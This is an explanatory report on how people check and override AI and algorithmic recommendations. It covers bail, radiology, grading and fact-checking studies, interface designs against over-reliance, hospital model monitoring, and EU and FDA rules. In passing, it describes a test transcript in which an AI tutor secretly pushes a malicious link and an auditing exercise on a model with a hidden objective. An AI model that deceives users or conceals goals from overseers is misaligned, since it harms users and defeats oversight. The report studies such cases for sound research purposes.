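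The radiology study measures accuracy as agreement with a panel of experts. If the panel and the participants tend to misread the same shadows, some shared mistakes will count as correct answers, and the AI may be marked wrong when it is right. However, the results held up when the researchers used other definitions of the right answer, including one restricted to cases on which the panel was clear. The bail study uses real outcomes, but it can only estimate averages, not whether any particular override was a mistake.

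Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Let *R* be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. In a simplified version of the model,

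final odds = own odds × *R*<sup>*b*</sup>

A person who gives the AI the right weight has *b* = 1. If *b* is below 1, the person gives it too little weight. The researchers call this "automation neglect" and estimate that radiologists show it. Suppose that a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 8. Her probability should rise to 67%. If *b* is 0.5, it rises only to 41%, and she may dismiss a condition that is probably there.

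Automation neglect alone can't explain why the predictions sometimes did harm. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the prediction rests mostly on a shadow the radiologist has already considered, it may add evidence with a strength of only 2. Her probability should then rise from 20% to 33%. If she treats the strength as 8 and gives it half weight, she reaches 41%, which is too high even though she underweighted the prediction.

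This complicates the advice that radiologists should simply trust the AI more. Giving its predictions more weight would help when they add information the radiologist doesn't have, but hurt when they repeat what the radiologist has already seen. The best combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own readings had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could help.

### Teachers who let an AI's harsh marks stand

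A recent experiment with teachers is evidence against the view that professionals are too ready to overrule algorithms. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, along with a checklist showing which answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, since the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, and asked all of them what mark the work deserved.

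The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. It doesn't compare groups of students. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if teachers thought a colleague had suggested it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had, an increase of about 14%. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the estimated increase to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

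The teachers deferred more to the AI, at least when it was strict. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered the questions about competence after they had given their marks, and they rated human markers as more able in both situations. Because every suggested mark was wrong, the experiment could detect only deference to bad advice. It could not show whether the same teachers would also reject many of the AI's correct marks.

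### Proposals to limit overrides

If most overrides do harm, an organisation can try to reduce them. It might allow them only on certain grounds, make them harder to make, record them and learn from the results, or take some decisions away from people.

A restriction could follow Meehl's example and allow an override only when the person can name a relevant fact that the model doesn't use, such as a broken leg, and not just a feeling about the case. The city in the bail study already had a rule of this type for the court officers who prepared the reports, although judges could override the tool for any reason. The officers could recommend departing from the tool only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Requiring a supervisor's approval may therefore reduce the number of overrides without balancing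 them between detention and release, perhaps because officials expect more trouble if they release a defendant who commits a crime than if they detain one who wouldn't have.

An organisation can discourage overrides by asking for a written explanation or by holding people responsible if an override goes wrong. Recommendations may already discourage overrides on their own. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Camner McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predicted risk did not. Albright interprets this to mean that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation, and so are more exposed to blame if they departed from one.

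But discouraging overrides more strongly doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure had not made their decisions more accurate. Such pressure is useful only if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones, and judges worried about the consequences of overriding may stop making either kind.

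Recording overrides would let an organisation find out who overrides well, but only with a great deal of data. The judges in the bail study had an average of about 610 cases each, and the estimates were still too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge performed. A hospital with 30 overrides per doctor is very unlikely to be able to rank its doctors, but it could pool the records and learn which reasons for overriding tend to be good ones. Skill seems to persist, since judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to consider what the best ones consider, and constraining the least skilled where teaching fails.

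Agarwal and colleagues propose that the AI read every X-ray and that its prediction determine who makes the diagnosis. Some cases go to the AI alone and others to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer. Few go to a radiologist with AI assistance, because the radiologists in the experiment were so bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment. Assistance also made them about 4% slower. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI.

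### What a limit on overrides can cost

People may have information that the model lacks. The child-abuse hotline workers had the correct family records when their tool did not, and patients' clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate. A ban on overrides would also have stopped the 10% of bail judges who improved on the tool from doing so. An organisation can avoid some of this loss by adding useful information to the model. But clinical histories are hard to collect for training, for legal and practical reasons, and nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that would make a prediction wrong.

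The outcome in the records may also differ from what the decision is meant to achieve. Bail is unusually favourable to the argument for fewer overrides because the law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges might still have cared most about violence, or about treating racial groups equally. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new arrests for violent crimes and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness. Some doubt remains because a new arrest depends on the actions of the police as well as the defendant.

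The objection is stronger where a decision has several legitimate aims. A sentencing judge may consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a risk score isn't necessarily predicting a different risk. Some of the Greek teachers made a similar point about marking. They wanted to allow for illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home, which an AI that marks only the answers would ignore. Whether a mark should reflect such things depends on what marks are for, and accuracy figures can't settle that.

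Finally, a model can fail suddenly, and a limit on overrides that made sense last year may then do great harm. The city in the bail study stopped using its tool in early 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews. An organisation that had banned overrides would have to notice such a change centrally and quickly, and its staff might be out of practice at objecting. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a model's large advantage in accuracy can erode people's willingness to correct it, which they call a "dominance trap".

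Whether a person's overrides improve accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model is. Suppose a reader corrects 40% of a model's wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 10% of its right ones. If the model is 90% accurate, the reader lowers accuracy to 85%. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% and the reader's habits stay the same, the reader raises it to 70%. Banning overrides would therefore raise accuracy by five percentage points while the model worked well, but lower it by ten after the model's accuracy fell.

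## The view that better design can match reliance to reliability

Researchers who favour better design think people follow wrong outputs and overrule right ones largely because of what a system shows them, and when. A radiologist who sees only the word "tumour" beside a scan has little to help her decide whether to believe it. If the screen also showed her which outputs were most likely to be wrong, she could check those carefully and accept the rest. Telling her to trust the model more, or less, in general wouldn't achieve this, because she needs to trust it more on some scans and less on others.

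The view owes much to *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See argued that people use trust as a substitute for understanding when a system is too complicated to follow in detail. Trust depends on people's beliefs about the system, and those beliefs depend on the information they get, much of it from the system's own display. A designer can therefore change how much people trust the system, and so how much they rely on it, by changing the display.

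One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. US investigators found that the satellite receiver had lost its antenna connection and that its display showed little sign of this beyond a few small letters. A sceptic about human checks would blame complacency, but someone who favours better design would question a display that made a lost signal look so much like a good one.

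Lee and See also distinguish how much people trust a system from "resolution", their term for how closely that trust follows changes in what the system can do. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer thinks every output has a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer has the right amount of trust on average, but cannot tell which outputs to check.

### A test for any design

A new design can improve decisions by making people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or simply by making them accept more outputs. The two effects are easy to confuse because accepting more outputs usually raises accuracy when the model is better than the person.

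The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how to separate them. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, which was correct for 75% of the listings, according to three car experts. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Others also saw written explanations, and a third group saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

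| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw both additions made about five percentage points more correct decisions than those who saw only the overall verdict, but they followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. The difference *c* − *w* is the share of wrong outputs that people correct minus the share of right outputs that they overturn. It is 0 for someone who overrides at random and 100 points for someone who overrides every wrong output and no right ones. It was nearly the same in the two groups, at 11.6 points for people who saw only the verdict and 12.8 points for people who saw everything.

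Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. The 9.6-point drop in *w* applied to three quarters of the listings and the 8.4-point drop in *c* to one quarter, so the net gain was 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or 5.1 points. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by about a point. A design that works by raising acceptance will therefore lower accuracy if the model becomes unreliable enough.

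Across all four groups, participants overrode the advice 30.5% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. So 32% of their overrides were of wrong advice, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random which advice to override. Even the best group was eight percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

On listings where the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.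 That might change in a real workplace, where disagreement could be a sign of error and people could learn this from experience. In the study, participants never found out which of their answers were right.

The difference *c* − *w* must approach zero as people get close to accepting everything or rejecting everything, so it works best for comparing groups that override at similar rates. It is still a much better guide than accuracy alone to whether a design helps people find errors.

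### Explanations

Explanations are the most obvious way to help people spot a wrong output. If a model's explanation makes no sense, the reader should become suspicious. Many experiments seemed to confirm that explanations lead to better decisions.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. This was a problem because anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like a success.

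Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

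A possible remedy is to show the evidence for the alternative answer as well. Suppose a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the system highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and accept that the review is positive. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found less over-reliance when they highlighted the evidence for both answers, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw the evidence for one. Highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

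Experts don't seem to benefit much more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation of it. The second increase could easily be due to chance. The surgeons worked through the three versions in sequence, so practice or a second look may also account for some of the improvement.

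*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over a certain age. The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, and for the biased model they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who understood the heat map therefore had good reason to ignore the prediction.

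Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both models, as we'd expect if they helped clinicians recognise errors. But the improvement with the biased model was not statistically significant, and most of the loss in accuracy remained.

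A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model. It can give a doctor a reason to doubt the model only if the doctor knows which parts should have influenced it and takes the time to compare the two. A busy doctor may instead take the highlighted area as a sign that the model has found something.

### Making an answer cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why so many explanations fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. An explanation will therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In the earlier formula for when a check is worth making, a useful explanation lowers *k*, the effort the check takes.

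They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes. An AI told participants which exit was correct, and its explanation was a path drawn through the maze. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is quick. The explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard but made little difference when they were easy, because participants could then check the answer almost as quickly without an explanation.

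This would account for the weak results from most other explanations. A reader given a paragraph on why an AI classified a car as overpriced still has to estimate what the car is worth. Many predictions are even harder to check, because no explanation can prove, for example, that a defendant will come to court.

For some tasks, the system can provide evidence instead of an argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and compared their accuracy on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident.

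Only one version helped people when the assistant was right without harming them when it was wrong. This version showed the search results and quotations but left out the reasoning and the verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the evidence were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, they were accurate 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. The difference *c* − *w* therefore rose from about 33 to 43 points, far more than in the used-car experiment. (The 2.5-point gain on wrong verdicts could be due to chance, but the evidence at least did no measurable harm.)

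People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. The extra material made the assistant more persuasive whether or not its answer was right.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge a complication in this result. The assistant can find the right web page but misread it and give a wrong verdict. People who saw only the evidence may therefore have had a reliable source even on sentences the assistant got wrong. In practice, though, this is a reason to show the evidence.

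More seriously, the benefit didn't last. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then made no significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help. An employer who tested the display on new staff would need to test it again after they had learned the job.

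### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the model's estimate of how likely each prediction is to be right, so that reviewers can concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 90 are correct. It gives high confidence to 80 predictions, 78 of them correct, and low confidence to the other 20, 12 of them correct. A reviewer who checks only the 20 low-confidence cases will see 8 of the 10 errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, checking 20 cases would cover only about 2 errors.

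A confidence display is useful only if the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which an AUC can measure. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every case would be well calibrated.

The AUC for the same model can be high on one task and near chance on another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared dozens of ways to calculate the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On a mixed set of difficult questions, the best method had an AUC of 0.81. But when the model had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving deceptively, every method had an AUC close to 0.5, even though the model was right about 77% of the time. Because the confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on that task, displaying them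 would have been useless, and recalibrating them couldn't have helped.

Even useful confidence figures may not affect people as intended. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checking assistant's confidence was fairly well calibrated and never above 62% on the 280 hardest sentences. Figures that low should have made readers careful. But when the assistant was wrong, people who saw both its verdict and its confidence did significantly worse than people with no help. Seeing the verdict alone had no significant effect on those sentences. Perhaps even a low number makes a verdict look more scientific.

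A safer use of confidence may be to decide who handles a case. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge a sentence whenever its confidence was above 62%, and gave the remaining sentences to people who saw the evidence but not the AI's verdict. When the majority view of several raters decided each of those remaining sentences, the combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues proposed something similar for chest X-rays. People are bad at judging how much weight an AI's verdict deserves, and both arrangements spare them from having to do so. But nobody looks at the cases where the model is confidently wrong.

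### Nudging doctors towards the doubtful cases

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial showed that wrong advice could mislead physicians with AI training, tested a nudge in a 2026 randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It is the first trial discussed here in which practising doctors saw a warning that differed from case to case. The 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

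The nudge had two parts. The first was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, which gives a doctor a sensible starting point but is the same for every case. The second was a traffic light with a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, calculated by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the recommendations.

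An overall gain is some evidence that the nudge passes the test by helping physicians tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. Exactly half the recommendations were faulty, so a physician who simply rejected more of them would do better on the faulty ones and worse on the sound ones, and the two effects might roughly cancel. But physicians can often reach the right diagnosis on their own, so rejecting a sound recommendation may lower their accuracy very little. In that case, general distrust would also raise the average score. Separate scores for sound and faulty recommendations would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

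The traffic light may also work less well on a model's natural mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, so nothing made the other models likely to share them. If ChatGPT misdiagnoses a rare disease because the medical literature contains little about it, models trained on much the same literature may well rate the wrong diagnosis green, which would give a doctor more reason to accept it.

### Making people think before they see the answer

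Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think harder, rather than to change the information they get. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. In one version, participants gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait before the AI's answer appeared, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

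Participants in these groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than participants who saw its suggestions and explanations straight away. Some over-reliance remained, and people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. The benefit was greater on average for people who enjoy mental effort, who may need forcing least.

The poor ratings matter because employers usually choose software partly by asking staff what they like. They may reject a system that staff dislike unless somebody also measures the errors it prevents. People who dislike a step may also bypass it, for example by typing any answer into the first box to see the AI's answer.

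A design that reduces over-reliance does not necessarily pass the test, because people could rely less on the AI by rejecting more of its advice, right or wrong, as Reader B did in the earlier example. Cognitive forcing seems more likely than most designs to help people tell right advice from wrong, since a person who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. But the comparison helps only if the person's own answer is reasonably good, and cognitive forcing has not protected people from a system that was getting worse.

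Asking reviewers to answer first also produces the independent judgements that Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance require. Most workplaces don't have such judgements. An employer that collected them could find out whether reviewers change their minds in the right cases.

### Splitting the task

Another way to stop people deferring to a model's answer is to hide it from them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answer each, and state its confidence. People then answered the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. People could see the model's answers to the smaller questions, but not its answer to the original question.

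The researchers compared this with a simpler form of help, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

| Correct answers | No help | Two likely answers | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI alone was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| When the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

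Showing two answers clearly helped when the AI was right. The smaller gain when it was wrong could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on those questions. Splitting the task didn't produce this imbalance, so it avoided over-reliance, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. Splitting seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts in turn, such as identifying a politician from a series of clues. People can look up each fact separately, and a mistake in one is fairly easy to find. On a small set of these questions, the split task gave the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI.

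It got every question about deception wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions on topics such as weeds and how to keep cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people had no chance to notice. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is splitting, which might fix this example. But the way a task is split determines what everyone else will look at, and a model that has missed the main issue in a question is likely to leave it out of the smaller questions too.

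Better design also can't help much where people have little to add. Across the full range of tasks, the AI was wrong and the majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between the AI's answer and the majority's could have raised accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points above the AI's. A larger gain would require a design that helped people find answers that neither they nor the AI had found alone, as the quotations in the fact-checking study may sometimes have done. These participants were not specialists, and a chemist would have had more to contribute on the chemistry questions.

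## The view that organisations must supervise a model after deployment

People who favour organised monitoring think the other views focus too much on the moment when one person looks at one output. A careful reader with a well-designed screen still sees only their own cases. A model's reliability also depends on where and how people use it, so a developer can't establish it once and for all before launch. A risk score may work well on a surgical ward and badly on a maternity ward, or work well until the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units. US banking regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

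Suppose a hospital uses a model to score every adult patient's risk of deteriorating (a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or death) within 24 hours. About 600 patients deteriorate each year, and the model fails to flag 20% of them. If that share rises to 30%, the model misses 180 patients a year instead of 120. But if 100 nurses share the 600 patients equally, each nurse looks after six of them a year, and the average number missed per nurse rises from 1.2 to 1.8. No nurse could distinguish that rise from bad luck, but someone who counted the missed patients among all 600 could.

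The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more weight to the individual check. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still stop an output before it takes effect. This is an advantage over supervision, which usually finds a fault only after it has affected several patients. But the EDPS also warns that operators may lack the authority or confidence to depart from a recommendation. Where they rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A hospital that does this can't count on its nurses to make up for the model's mistakes, so it has to know how many the model makes.

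### One hospital model, step by step

The hospital's work begins before launch, when it writes down what the score is for and who may rely on it. Ward nurses and the emergency response team may use it to decide which patients to see sooner. Nobody may use it for children, or to decide who is well enough to go home. A busy bed manager could easily read a low score as permission to discharge someone, but the developer trained the model on patients whom nurses were watching, so a low score is weak evidence that a patient would be safe at home.

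Next, the hospital needs a baseline. For three months it runs the model without showing staff the scores, then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It also records how many alerts the model would have raised each day, how many would have been correct, and how the results differ between wards and age groups. The model misses 30 of the 150 patients who deteriorate. The developer's test results can't replace this baseline because they come from other patients and record systems. A clean baseline would be hard to collect later, because once nurses can see the scores, they may treat a flagged patient in time to prevent the deterioration, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

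The hospital then names an owner for the model, say a senior doctor with a data analyst's help. The banking regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to admit it and the standing to get it fixed. The analyst may have the expertise but lack the standing, and the manager who persuaded the hospital to buy the model may have the standing without being independent. The hospital may therefore need a second person to review the owner's conclusions. It also needs a deputy, so that supervision continues if the owner changes jobs.

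For every score, the hospital logs the model's version, the inputs, the time, what staff did and what happened to the patient. A nurse who overrides an alert records the reason in a few words. Inputs are easy to leave out because everyone looks at the score. But the glitch at the child-abuse hotline was in the inputs, and routinely comparing them with the family records could have exposed it.

Each month the owner and a colleague read the file of every patient who deteriorated without an alert, about ten at first, and another 40 files chosen at random from the alerts and overrides. If they read only alerts, they would find false alarms but none of the patients the model missed. They form their own view of each case before looking at the score, because they are as prone to automation bias as anyone else.

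The hospital must also decide in advance what result would make it act. It might, for example, investigate whenever the model misses more than 40 of the 150 patients who deteriorate in a quarter. If the model still misses 20% on average, that will happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the true miss rate has risen to 30%, it will happen in nearly 80% of quarters. Lowering the limit to 35 would raise the chance of catching the decline to about 96%, but would also cause a false alarm roughly every two years. That is probably worthwhile when an investigation takes a few days and a missed deterioration can kill. Some statistical methods can detect a decline faster than a quarterly count, but somebody still has to choose how many false alarms to accept. Supervision also can't replace the nurse's judgement at the bedside, because by the end of the first bad quarter the model will have missed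 about 15 more patients than it used to.

Someone needs the authority to act on a bad result at short notice. The hospital might let the owner restrict the model to certain wards, and let the medical director roll it back to an earlier version or withdraw it. Rolling back helps if an update caused the fault, but probably not if the patients or the records have changed. Withdrawal is realistic only if nurses still know how to assess patients without the score. The EDPS cites Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, as an example of oversight without authority. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

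The hospital repeats its baseline after any substantial change, such as a new version of the model, a new record system, or a new ward for a different kind of patient. The banking regulators accept that an urgent need sometimes leaves no time to validate a model before its first use. In that case they recommend telling users about the model's limitations, and limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could treat an urgent update in the same way, for instance by lowering the limit from 40 to 35 until it has repeated the baseline.

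### What practitioners find difficult

These steps can be difficult to carry out. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report in March as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, then sorted the participants' comments by theme. They put the attendance at over 250, although their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They focused mainly on generative AI, but most of their findings also apply to a hospital risk score.

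Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, each of which would cover something different at the hospital.

| Category | What it measures | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Patients missed per quarter |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Scores that arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How quickly nurses respond to alerts |
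| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Unauthorised changes to patient data |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and standards | Whether logs go back far enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups wait longer for care |

Participants complained of a lack of standards. They often didn't know what to measure, or what to do once they had found an anomaly. A national standard could help with the second problem more than the first, because the right measure depends on the use. The hospital cares about patients the model misses, while a bank may care most about loans that fail. The correct answers needed to check a model's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Checking is unusually easy for the hospital, which learns within a day whether a patient has deteriorated.

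A developer may also not know how customers use a model unless they report back, and customers usually can't see how the developer built it. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A hospital that notices more missed patients may similarly be unable to tell why.

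Rao and colleagues list five gaps in human factors, more than in any other category. Organisations know little about who uses their systems, what users are trying to do, and how people and systems change each other over time. One participant wanted to track "interpretive drift", which is how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. Such drift could harm the hospital even if its model stayed the same. If nurses answered alerts within ten minutes in the first month but took up to an hour by the twelfth, patients would be worse off, and the hospital wouldn't learn this from a count of missed patients.

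Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject, but it might also reflect who attended. Rao and colleagues asked people what was difficult, so their findings don't show how much harm good monitoring prevents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it.

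- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.
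- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

Some of these duties are weaker than the evidence suggests they need to be. Training about automation errors only partly protected Skitka's students, so awareness alone is not enough. Six months of logs would also be too little for the hospital, which needs more than a year of logs to compare one winter with the last.

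Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to systems, such as many medical devices, that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so in practice its monitoring duty probably has to wait for them. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

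The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use on the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that adopted its model in July 2028 and never updated it could therefore stay outside these duties indefinitely, although EU medical device law has its own monitoring rules for manufacturers. The exemption is poorly suited to the problem, because a model can get worse when the patients or the records change, even if its design stays the same, and this is more likely if nobody updates it.

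In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some hospital models as medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans encourage manufacturers to revalidate their models, but they cover changes to the model, not changes in a hospital's patients.

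In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response when performance falls. The comment period closed that December. The request created no duties. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software, but the guidance covers which tools the agency regulates, not how hospitals should monitor them. US law leaves some of this software outside the FDA's control, partly on the ground that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. People who doubt that human checks work would consider this a poor reason to supervise the software less.

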